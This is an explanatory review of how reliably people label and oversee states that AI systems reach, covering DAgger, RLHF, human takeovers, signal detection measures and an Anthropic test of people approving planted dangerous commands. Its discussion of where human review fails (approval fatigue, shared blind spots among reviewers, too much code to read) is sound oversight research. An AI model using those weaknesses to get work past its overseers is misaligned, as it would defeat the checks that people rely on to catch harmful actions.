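# How well people judge situations that only an AI would create

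## Why people are asked to judge situations they have never met

Most methods for training or supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system depend at some point on a person who looks at what the system has done, or is about to do, and records what would have been right. These people usually know the task well from doing it themselves, but a system that acts on its own can end up in situations that a competent person would have avoided. It isn't obvious how much of their skill carries over to those situations. If little does, the system is learning from bad advice, or its safety depends on somebody who can't tell that anything is wrong.

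In a Berkeley robotics experiment reported in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four on a table. The arm could only swing at its base and extend or retract. When the students drove it with a game controller, they pushed forward and from side to side until an object came free. The arm then ran on its own, having learned from only twenty demonstrations, and did badly. It ended up in parts of the table where the right move was to back off or change direction sharply, which a person doing the task by hand rarely needs to do. A student then watched a video of the run at half speed and used a mouse to mark the movement the arm should have made. The student never saw whether that movement would have worked, because the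 video continued with the arm's own mistake.

### How a system drifts away from its teachers

The following terms come from machine learning. A *state* is the situation a system is in at one moment, such as a board position, a road scene or a half-finished answer. For the Berkeley arm, the state was the overhead camera's picture of the table. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The arm's policy was a neural network that took in the picture and output a small rotation and a small extension. A *label* is a person's recorded judgement of a state or an output. It can be the right action, a score, a preference or an approval.

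A *distribution* describes which situations occur and how often. An expert's *habitual distribution* is the distribution of situations they regularly meet in their own practice. A motorway driver's, for example, includes a lot of steady traffic and almost no time facing the wrong way.

The simplest way to teach a policy is to record what an expert does in each state and fit the policy to the recording. The recording covers only states from the expert's own runs, but once the system acts for itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several reasons why the system will eventually make a mistake: the network may be too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, there may be too few demonstrations, the sensors may be noisy, or the same action may not always have the same effect. A mistake leaves the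 system in a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where the policy has less data to guide it, so another mistake is more likely. In Santana's example, a learner slightly misjudges a turn and ends up in a dead end that no demonstrator entered.

Even a policy that copies its teacher correctly 99 times out of 100 has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times), and that figure ignores the way one error leads to others. *Covariate shift* is the term for the resulting difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A well-known remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is to have an expert label the states that the learner visits. This helps the learner, but the expert then has to judge unfamiliar situations.

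An *AI-visited state* is a situation that results from the AI's actions, whether or not a person would ever have reached it. Many of these states are ordinary. On a good run, the Berkeley arm passes through positions that any operator would recognise, so a situation produced by a machine is not necessarily strange to the judge.

### Three kinds of judgement

When a person marks the arm's correct movement, they tell the learner how to improve its action, which *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) calls *corrective* feedback. It is widely used in imitation learning, where a system learns to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Each answer gives the learner a lot of information but takes a lot of skill, since knowing exactly how far the arm should turn is harder than noticing that it has gone wrong.

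To give *evaluative* feedback, a person only has to score an outcome or pick the better of two. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers wanted a way to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't necessarily demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, so the method was meant from the start to have people judge things they don't do themselves.

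That approach became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning large language models. People compare a model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

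People supervising a system that is already running may also have to take control of it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides such oversight into monitoring and intervening. A *takeover*, when a person resumes control from an automated system, requires both, because the person has to notice that something is going wrong and then respond correctly.

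People who teach robots also use takeovers for training. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator wears a headset that shows the robot's predicted path in the room, and holds down a trigger to take over when the path looks wrong. Each takeover produces both an action label and a comparison, because the software records the operator's movement and marks it as better than the one the policy had proposed.

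Deciding not to step in is also a judgement, though it is easy to overlook. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a cloth-folding robot, records expert corrections only while a person is in control, and uses the rate of interventions as a practical sign of whether the robot needs more corrections. A falling rate may well mean that the robot has improved, but the rate would also fall if the operator had stopped watching closely.

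Some systems choose when to ask a person for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests help when a state looks risky or new. It detects newness by running several policies and checking whether they disagree. Asking only in these states saves the expert's time, but it can also mean that the expert sees mostly odd cases. A state that is new to the robot may be routine to the human, and the method cannot check for this.

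### Why a judgement goes wrong

Unfamiliarity is only one reason people mislabel a situation. It is the sole cause when a judge who knows the field has rarely or never seen that kind of situation and would have done better on a familiar one that was just as hard. Few experiments include that comparison. Most only count errors, which can also have several other causes.

Some cases are hard for anyone to judge. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked machine-written summaries of passages and missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Reading a passage and its summary is a familiar task, so difficulty seems a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity. In other cases, which Casper and colleagues treat separately, the judge lacks information that expertise can't supply, such as how far away an object is in a flat picture.

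Operators can have little time to judge what they see. The headset preview used by Jiang and colleagues covers 30 steps at 20 steps a second, which gives the operator a second and a half of the robot's future movement to inspect. An operator who would spot a bad path in ten seconds of study may well miss it in that time.

People's attention lapses. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Since the commands were plainly dangerous, difficulty and strangeness don't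 seem to be the main reasons testers approved them. The decline over the session is what we would expect if people had stopped reading the requests.

The testers had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them more careless than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check. But data from ordinary use support the same conclusion: users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

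Finally, there can be too much to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another, largely with an AI model. The change added more than a million lines. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each line, which is too little time to review it, would need about 555 hours, or fourteen working weeks. Willison (2026), on a programming blog, asked how anyone could responsibly accept such a change. The answer was a test suite with a million assertions, together with adversarial code review. Human review would fall short here even if people correctly judged every line they read, because most lines would never be judged.

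In practice, the causes occur together. A driver who takes the wheel back from an automated car may face an odd scene, with a few seconds to act, after half an hour of doing nothing. If the driver brakes when swerving was right, the error alone isn't enough to tell whether the strange scene, the lack of time or the long inactivity caused it. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Extra time won't help a driver who wouldn't have known what to do anyway, and practice on strange scenes won't help one who wasn't looking.

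### How to measure a judge

To measure accuracy, researchers need *ground truth*, an answer known independently of the judge. They often create it by planting errors, as Anthropic did. The *hit rate* is the share of bad items the judge rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items the judge rejects. Anthropic's 13.6% is a hit rate. The post gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the testers couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones or were approving almost everything regardless.

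A judge can do very well at catching errors or at accepting correct work while doing badly at the other. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, rather than people, check restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. Together the models caught more than 99% of the errors. But one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when each came with a long account of the checks supposedly behind it.

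Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI, combines the two rates into a pair of more useful quantities. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the judge tells bad work from good. A judge who rejects half of everything at random scores 0, and one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms scores about 2. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence of a fault the judge requires before rejecting work. A judge with a high positive c lets most things pass.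 The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

A single accuracy score doesn't show what kinds of errors people make. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two designs of AI decision aid and found that people could perform equally well overall with either but show different patterns of error. Expertise in the subject did not prevent these differences.

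Often no ground truth is available, so people tend to rely on agreement and assume that if two qualified reviewers give the same answer, it is probably right. That inference works when the reviewers make their mistakes independently. But suppose two programmers with similar training each review the same 100 AI-written code changes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. Sixteen of the faults are of a kind neither programmer has seen before.

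| Code changes | Number | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | approves | approves |
| Sound | 5 | rejects | approves |
| Sound | 5 | approves | rejects |
| Faulty in a familiar way | 4 | rejects | rejects |
| Faulty in an unfamiliar way | 16 | approves | approves |

The reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 changes, but each catches only 4 of the 20 faulty ones. That is a hit rate of 20%, with a false-alarm rate of about 6% and a d′ of roughly 0.7. Each reviewer judges 79 changes correctly, compared with 80 for someone who approved all 100 without reading them.

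The second reviewer hardly helps. If one rejection is enough to block a change, the pair still catch 4 faults but block ten sound changes, where one reviewer would have blocked five. Two reviewers with the same 20% hit rate would have caught 36% of the faults if their misses were independent. Sending the disagreements to a senior colleague would not catch more faults either, since all ten concern sound changes. If the two reviewers discussed those ten and settled them correctly, they would agree on every change but still catch only 20% of the faults.

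The false alarms in this example are *random errors*, which average out over many labels, while the misses are *systematic errors*, which go in the same direction each time and don't average out. Casper and colleagues note that the mistakes of people who label AI outputs can be correlated. This seems likely for unfamiliar states, because experts in one field tend to have learned from much the same situations. If a hundred reviewers with this training voted on each case, the majority would correct every false alarm in the table, but all hundred would approve the sixteen unfamiliar faults.

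## What training methods assume about the person who labels

Fitting a policy to a recording of an expert is usually called *behavioural cloning*. Developers can hold back part of the recording and measure the error rate, *e*, which is how often the policy's choice differs from the expert's.

The weakness is that *e* describes the expert's states, and the policy will soon be in its own. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and each step can cost at most 1. The chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a run is at most *Te*. After that, *e* gives no information about what the policy will do, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at every step, or *T* in total. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the extra cost, compared with the expert's own:

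extra cost of cloning ≤ T²e

Doubling the length of the task quadruples the limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the limit is tight, meaning that a cloned policy really does this badly on some tasks. If a policy copies its teacher correctly 99 times out of 100, the limit over 100 steps is 100. That is already the worst possible total for 100 steps, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

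Ross and colleagues also tested cloning on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart round a track floating in space, and a simple policy learned to steer from the recorded laps. Adding more laps didn't reduce how often the kart fell off. The person's laps were nearly all alike, so they included few examples of getting back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings included no examples of what to do when pressed against one.

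### Labelling the states the learner reaches

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same work, fills this gap by going back to the expert in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and its own mistakes help determine which states it visits.
3. The expert labels every visited state with the action they would have taken there.
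4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier ones.
5. The developer trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation. In some versions the expert also controls some of the steps during early rounds, because a poor first policy wastes labels on states that a better one would never visit. But *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts find it hard to give corrections. Human-gated DAgger avoids this by letting the expert decide when to take over.

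The expert labelled one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off the track. Mario learned to get unstuck because the expert had labelled the states where Mario was stuck.

DAgger also collects more labels than a single recording does, which could explain the improvement by itself. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) controls for the number of labels. With 26,373 labels each, a cloned policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts and a DAgger policy in 87.8%. Even with 111,555 labels, the cloned policy reached only 78.8%, against 90.7% for DAgger. Most of DAgger's advantage therefore came from which situations were labeled.

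The theoretical guarantee improves as well. Let *e* now be the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. Imagine a run in which the learner acts first and the expert takes over partway through. Letting the learner act for one more step changes the cost only if the two would choose differently at that step, which happens with probability *e* on average. Let *u* be the most that one such wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Extending the learner's share one step at a time, until it covers all *T* steps, gives:

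extra cost of DAgger ≤ uTe, plus a constant

A small *u* means that mistakes are recoverable. If a kart drifts a little towards the edge, a good driver brings it back within a few steps, and the drift has almost no effect on the result. If a robot drops a glass, no later action helps, and *u* can be as large as the number of steps left in the task. In the worst case, *u* grows in proportion to *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

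The full theorem also requires the number of rounds to be roughly proportional to *uT*, and the training method to come close, on average over the rounds, to the best single policy in hindsight. The *e* is the error of that best policy, so the guarantee is useful only if some available policy can fit the expert's labels on all these states.

### What happens to the guarantee when the expert is wrong

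Ross and colleagues measure the learner against the expert, and the labels are the expert's own actions, so within the theorem no label can be wrong. The assumption that the expert is competent everywhere comes in through *u*, which is large if the expert can't recover from the learner's mistakes. An expert who drives well in the middle of the track but badly at its edge would make *u* large, even if a better driver could have recovered easily. To get a useful guarantee from DAgger, a developer has to assume that the expert's label is right, or nearly right, wherever the learner goes.

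A small change to the argument shows how much depends on this. Compare the learner with an ideal operator who takes the truly right action in every state, and let *u* be the cost of one wrong action when that operator takes over afterwards. Suppose the expert's label is wrong on a share *d* of the states the learner visits. The learner can miss the right action only by departing from the label or by following a wrong one, so its error against the right action is at most *e* + *d*. The limit on the extra cost, leaving out the constant, becomes:

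uT(e + d)

For a task of 100 steps, with an error rate of 0.01 and a *u* of 5, cloning's limit is 100 and DAgger's is 5 if the expert is perfect. DAgger's limit rises to 15 if the expert mislabels 2% of the states, and to 100, the same as cloning's, if the expert mislabels 19%. The table also gives the limit for other values of *u*.

| Share of wrong labels (d) | u = 1 | u = 5 | u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
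| 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.19 | 20 | 100 | 400 |

The two guarantees are equal when *d* = *e*(*T*/*u* − 1). If mistakes are easy to repair, DAgger can keep its advantage even with a very unreliable expert. If one mistake can do 20 steps' worth of damage, a 4% rate of wrong labels is enough to cancel that advantage.

These figures compare worst cases and don't predict how any real system will perform. Cloned policies often do much better than T²e. The example also assumes that the expert makes no mistakes in familiar states. It gives both methods the same *e*, although one is an error rate on the expert's states and the other on the learner's. A policy that has to handle strange states as well as ordinary ones may well fit its labels less closely.

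The formula shows that a percentage point of label error can do as much damage as a percentage point of learner error. Developers can usually reduce the learner's error with more data or a larger network, but neither makes the expert more accurate. Developers may not notice the expert's errors, because they measure *e* by comparing the policy with the labels.

### Random and systematic label errors

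Adding *e* and *d* treats all wrong labels alike, which is too pessimistic if the errors are random. Suppose the expert mislabels a certain kind of state one time in five, with each error independent of the others. If there are two possible actions and the learner adopts the more common label, it will be wrong about 6% of the time after five labels and less than once in 2,000 times after 25. It will still disagree with about a fifth of the labels because those labels are wrong.

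Averaging only works if the learner has several labels for states that it treats as similar. A strange state that comes up once gets one label, and the learner has nothing to average it with.

Now suppose the expert has a mistaken idea about this kind of state and labels it wrongly every time. All 25 labels agree, and the learner copies them. Its measured error on these states is zero, and more labels from the same expert won't reveal the mistake.

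Extra rounds of DAgger could make this worse. In the Mario experiment, early policies produced a lot of data in which Mario was stuck in the same place. The expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each action, so it was likely to label those states correctly. A person with a wrong idea about how to free Mario would have given the same wrong label repeatedly.

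*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a learner can recover from a noisy expert. This expert usually takes the action a "clean" expert would take, and otherwise takes a noisy one. The learner tries to match the clean expert. If the noisy expert performs the task, each noisy action changes what happens next, so the recording drifts away from what the clean expert would have done. At a noise rate of 5%, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no noise. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

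If the learner acts and the expert only labels, an expert's mistake affects one label but not the rest of the run. The number of rounds then grows no faster than about the square of the task's length. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) found that learning from fixed recordings of a noisy expert can require a prohibitive number of samples, and proposed an algorithm that chooses when to ask the expert for a label. Noise in the expert's actions is therefore a reason to label states the AI visits, provided the labels there are no worse than elsewhere.

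The result about the square of the length assumes that the learner is given the noise rate and the distribution of the noise over the possible actions. Nobody knows this about a human expert. Without further assumptions, even unlimited labels may not be enough to determine what the expert would do if there were no noise.

Sriraman and colleagues therefore prove a second result for unknown noise. The clean expert must always choose the same action in the same state, and the noise must satisfy

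r(1 + s) < 1

where *r* is an upper limit on the noise rate and *s* is the largest share of the noise that can fall on any single action. The right action gets at least 1 − *r* of the labels and any wrong one gets at most *rs*, so the condition guarantees that the right action is the most common label in every state. If no wrong action gets more than a tenth of the noise, the learner can cope with noise in about 90% of the labels. If all the noise can fall on one wrong action, the limit is just under half.

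This model applies a single noise rate to every state. An expert who is always right in nine-tenths of the states an AI visits and always wrong in the rest has an average error of only 10%. But neither guarantee covers this expert, because the right label never appears in the states the expert gets wrong. Unfamiliarity could easily produce errors like these, such as the 16 unfamiliar faults that both programmers approved.

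The experiments in the same work used AI models as teachers and added the noise artificially. In one, small language models were trained to add 31 numbers step by step and report the remainder after division by 7. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each step, and after its first error it produced only noise. With a method based on the theory, in which the student always took its own most likely next step and the teacher gave feedback on it, the students reached perfect accuracy. Models trained by cloning learned nothing, and neither did models trained by standard *on-policy distillation*, a relative of DAgger in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model gives feedback on each piece of text. The experiment is good evidence that learners can overcome scattered noise, but it didn't test a teacher with a consistent false belief.

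### When the expert makes no mistakes

With a clean expert, the case for asking the expert about the learner's own states is weaker than the T² bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the paper proves that the number of demonstrations needed to keep the learner's total reward within a fixed amount of the expert's grows in proportion to *T*, not T² as in the older analysis.

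The T²e bound remains correct for a given *e*, but the new analysis uses the extra information in longer demonstrations, which the older one did not. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the available policies, questioning the expert during training can't improve on the new result in the worst case. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses one set of parameters for all time steps.

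Robots with continuous actions are a harder case. A policy that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so counting mismatches isn't useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out small disturbances by itself. The result applies when the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and the policy is smooth, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can policies cloned from sufficiently varied demonstrations. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid the problem in general.

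### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Many learners can't represent their teacher's policy, perhaps because the network is too small or the robot lacks information that the person has. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases the gap between a cloned policy and the best policy available to the learner can grow with the length of the task. The same barrier applies to any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used when the learner can question the expert. Other methods can avoid this growth in principle, but they require a lot of computation.

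DAgger can fail here even if every label is correct. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves this with a two-step task and two candidate policies. In a driving analogy, one policy keeps to the main road and would drive very badly on a gravel track, which it almost never enters. The other often ends up on the gravel and drives badly there, though less badly than the first would. If the second policy happens to collect the data, most of the labelled states are on gravel, so the first looks worse and training keeps the second.

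Liu and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to states that the policy under evaluation would rarely reach. Their guarantee requires the teacher to supply the probability it assigns to every possible action in each visited state, and it limits how much of the average loss can come from rare, extreme runs. A person using a mouse can't supply those probabilities, though a language model can.

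A learner can also estimate how good each action is instead of copying the expert's choices. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that this can work even if the learner can't represent the expert's policy. The learner must be able to represent the expert's *value function*, which gives the total reward expected from taking a given action and then letting the expert continue. It must also be able to ask for the expert's action in states that it reaches itself. If the only assumption is that the learner can represent the value function, no method can learn efficiently from recordings alone.

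They compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, with an expert network 64 units wide and learners as narrow as two units. Cloning and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the learner shrank, while the value-based method still performed well at the smallest size. But the guarantee is still about matching the expert's results, and the value function depends on how well the expert would continue from the state the learner has reached.

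A learner's limits can also change which label is right. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but, without a sense of touch, can't insert it as deftly as a person would. The paper proposes letting such a learner practise from states that good policies within its own abilities would reach, and proves that this can help under certain conditions. Under DAgger, a person labelling that robot's states would record what they would do with their own hands, which could be the wrong instruction for a robot that can't feel the peg.

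## How good human labels are on states a robot has reached

The Berkeley experiment with the four clustered objects was an early test of whether people can label a learner's states as reliably as DAgger requires. Laskey and colleagues chose students who knew robotics but not the teaching methods being tested. Each student practised both methods and then drove the arm through 20 demonstrations, which trained a first policy. For ordinary demonstration, the student then gave 40 more with the game controller. For DAgger, the same student watched 40 of the policy's runs, in two rounds of 20, and marked the movements the arm should have made.

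The researchers tested each final policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40%. Every student taught both ways, so differences in skill between students can't explain the gap. Ten people is a small sample, and the researchers call their work a pilot study.

Laskey and colleagues had predicted the result. They expected the robot's mistakes to lead to situations that need complicated corrections, which are harder for a network to learn, and they expected people to struggle to label a video after the fact.

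The researchers tested each policy on runs held back from its own training data to check whether the corrections were harder to learn. The DAgger policies missed the labelled extension by 3.4 mm on average, against 2.1 mm for the others. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the standard error on the 3.4 mm figure is 1.0 mm, so the evidence looks weak. It's also ambiguous, because a network will fit labels badly whether they are inconsistent or correct but complicated.

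### What the low correlations measure

To check the labelling, the researchers asked five of the students to drive the arm through five more demonstrations each. The students then went through those runs and tried to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation they have in common, 36% for rotation and about 5% for extension.

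The students had just driven through these states themselves, but they labelled them with a mouse instead of a controller, and their marks had no effect on what happened next. The correlations therefore show how much worse people label when they aren't in control, not how badly they label strange states.

The figure for extension may also overstate that disadvantage. If the students pushed forward at nearly full speed most of the time, their speed varied little, and its correlation with their labels would be low even if most of the labels were about right.

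The study could have isolated the effect of unfamiliarity only if the students had labeled both their own runs and the robot's with the same mouse, and the researchers had known the right movement in both. Without that comparison, the 20-point gap could come from the lack of control, the strangeness of the states, the network's difficulty with a wider range of situations, or a mixture of these.

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, did have a ground truth. They showed 34 people twelve recorded runs in a driving simulator, made to resemble the runs of a half-trained DAgger policy. The participants turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done, but their steering did not affect the car. For the ground truth, a planning program calculated the best path to the goal from each point and the steering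 it required.

Each person's errors followed a pattern. Some people turned too far and others not far enough, and some were consistently early or late. Schrum and colleagues trained a network to recognise each person's habits and correct for them, which improved the labels by 63% on a run left out of training. A network can't predict random errors, so a large part of the error must have been systematic. Pooling several people's labels might remove some of this systematic error, if the oversteering and understeering roughly cancel out.

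This experiment would have counted a driver who preferred a wider, equally safe path as wrong, because the planner allowed only one correct path. The participants also didn't label any ordinary runs for comparison, so their errors may have come as much from using a steering wheel that had no effect on the car as from the car's unusual positions.

### Failures that need no human error

Laskey and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program supplied labels that were always correct. A simulated robot had to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid while avoiding penalty squares, with a 16% chance at each step of making a move other than the one selected. Across 100 random grids, DAgger beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model that couldn't represent the program's policy. With a large decision tree, which could represent it, both methods learned at the same rate and matched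 the program.

The researchers then made 30% of the labels random. Both methods needed more data, but both still reached the program's level. The noise was equally common in every square, so this doesn't test a labeller who is worse in unusual places. The simulations also don't explain the result with the students. A flexible learner removed DAgger's advantage on the grid, but DAgger did worse when the students trained a flexible learner.

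In another simulation, DAgger failed even though every label was correct. A linear policy had to steer a moving point to a target. In a region beyond the target, the point became four times as heavy and had to be steered differently. The demonstrations stayed out of that region, but DAgger's learner entered it and collected correct labels there. It then couldn't fit a single linear rule to the labels from both regions.

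The paper's proof reduces the problem to a tree with three left-or-right choices. The learner has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". Left is correct at the first step, and after that the correct choice matches the side of the tree the robot is on. A robot that chooses left at the first step still slips to the right side with probability *p*, which is at most a quarter. "Always left" is therefore better, because it makes 2*p* mistakes per run on average and "always right" makes one.

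With enough demonstrations, most labels are "left" and the learner picks the better policy. But DAgger starts from a limited number of demonstrations, and if more than three-quarters of them happen to include a slip, most labels are "right" and the first policy always chooses "right". That policy goes to the right side every time, and the expert labels each run left, right, right. "Right" therefore stays the majority label however many rounds follow, even though the expert never makes a mistake.

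The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. If *p* is a quarter, the chance is one in four with a single starting demonstration and less than one in a million with 20. The later proof by Liu, Wei and Zimmert, with its main road and gravel track, relies on the same trap. In both proofs, better labels wouldn't help because the learner is too limited to follow the expert everywhere.

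### Letting the person take control

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tried to improve the labels by giving the person real control. In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives while the person watches. When the person thinks the car is in an unsafe situation, they take over, steer it back to safety and return control to the policy. The software records labels only while the person is driving.

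This also changes which states the person labels. A takeover begins in a state the policy reached, but later states depend on the person's actions, so the situation should soon become more familiar. But the person also has to judge when to step in, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

Kelly and colleagues tested their human-gated method on a car weaving between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. In the ordinary DAgger condition, control switched at random from moment to moment between the person and the policy, with the person's share falling from 85% in the first round to about 44% in the fifth. In simulation, DAgger's policies became erratic in the later rounds, while the human-gated ones learned faster and more steadily. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times,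 DAgger's once and the human-gated policy never. They say that these road tests were too few to carry much statistical weight.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the erratic rounds to worse labels, which they think resulted from the steering feeling delayed as the person lost control. That seems plausible, but they inferred it from how well the policies drove and never compared the labels with correct steering. The later policies also had control more of the time, so they may have reached different states, which could have made the results unstable even if the labels were as good as before.

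### Late, inconsistent and hesitant takeovers

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined when people take over from a robot. Two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked the moment they would have intervened. For both, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds. Surprise can't fully explain this, since both operators had seen each video several times by the end. Every video showed a failure, so the test doesn't measure how often they would have intervened needlessly.

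Timing matters because some training methods treat an intervention as a label and penalise the action just before it. If the operator reacts late, the penalty falls on an action that came well after the mistake. If the timing varies, the same action is penalised in some runs and not in others. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the robot to predict the range of results an action could have, and to choose actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. On a simulated task of arranging boxes, this robot reached 94% success, well above a method that treats every intervention as an exact sign of failure. In the simulations, people chose only when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections, so the results are little evidence of how good human corrections are.

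Real takeovers can come too late to be useful. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that delays arose naturally when experts supervised a system, and some took control too late to prevent a crash. Developers often respond by discarding data around the takeover. According to *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the Sirius system drops the moments just before a takeover because a person needs time to react. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes learning across 96 robots, discards the start of the takeover.

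An operator's first actions after taking over from a robot can be poor labels. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that puts bread in a toaster and wipes a whiteboard. When it is about to fail, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset matches their pose to the robot's and takes control of its whole body. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or took a while to adjust before they made any progress. Human-gated DAgger trained its policy to imitate all of these movements. On both tasks, that policy often hesitated too and did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

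*ROVE* therefore separates the operator's period of adaptation from the recovery that follows. It trains a model to estimate how well the task is going and uses the estimates to favour the actions that help. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. A version that treated the whole takeover as recovery succeeded in 50% of whiteboard trials, compared with 65% for an otherwise identical version that separated the two periods. With 20 trials each, the difference is only three successes, which is weak evidence that the exact boundary matters.

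These operators presumably knew what a correct recovery looked like, but they had difficulty making an awkwardly posed robot perform it with little or no sense of touch. A learner that copies the recording can't distinguish these errors in control from errors in judgement.

The operator's skill with the controls also makes a large difference. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to finish a pushing task, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Human-gated DAgger reached an average success rate of 63% after an hour, but the lower end of the confidence interval was around 40%, and there was only one training run per operator. In a user study reported in *BlenDAgger* (2026), novices' corrections made a robot worse at scooping almonds, and its rate of full success fell to 0% under human-gated DAgger.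 The robot improved with a method that blended the person's commands with its own instead of switching abruptly between them.

### When labels on the learner's states help

Human corrections can also work very well. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) compared corrections with extra demonstrations for a robot with dexterous hands. With the same total number of episodes, policies trained with corrections did better across the four tasks that allowed takeovers. Each correction began from a saved state shortly before the failure, so the operators didn't have to rescue the robot after it had failed. Unlike the Berkeley students, they also controlled the robot and could see what it did.

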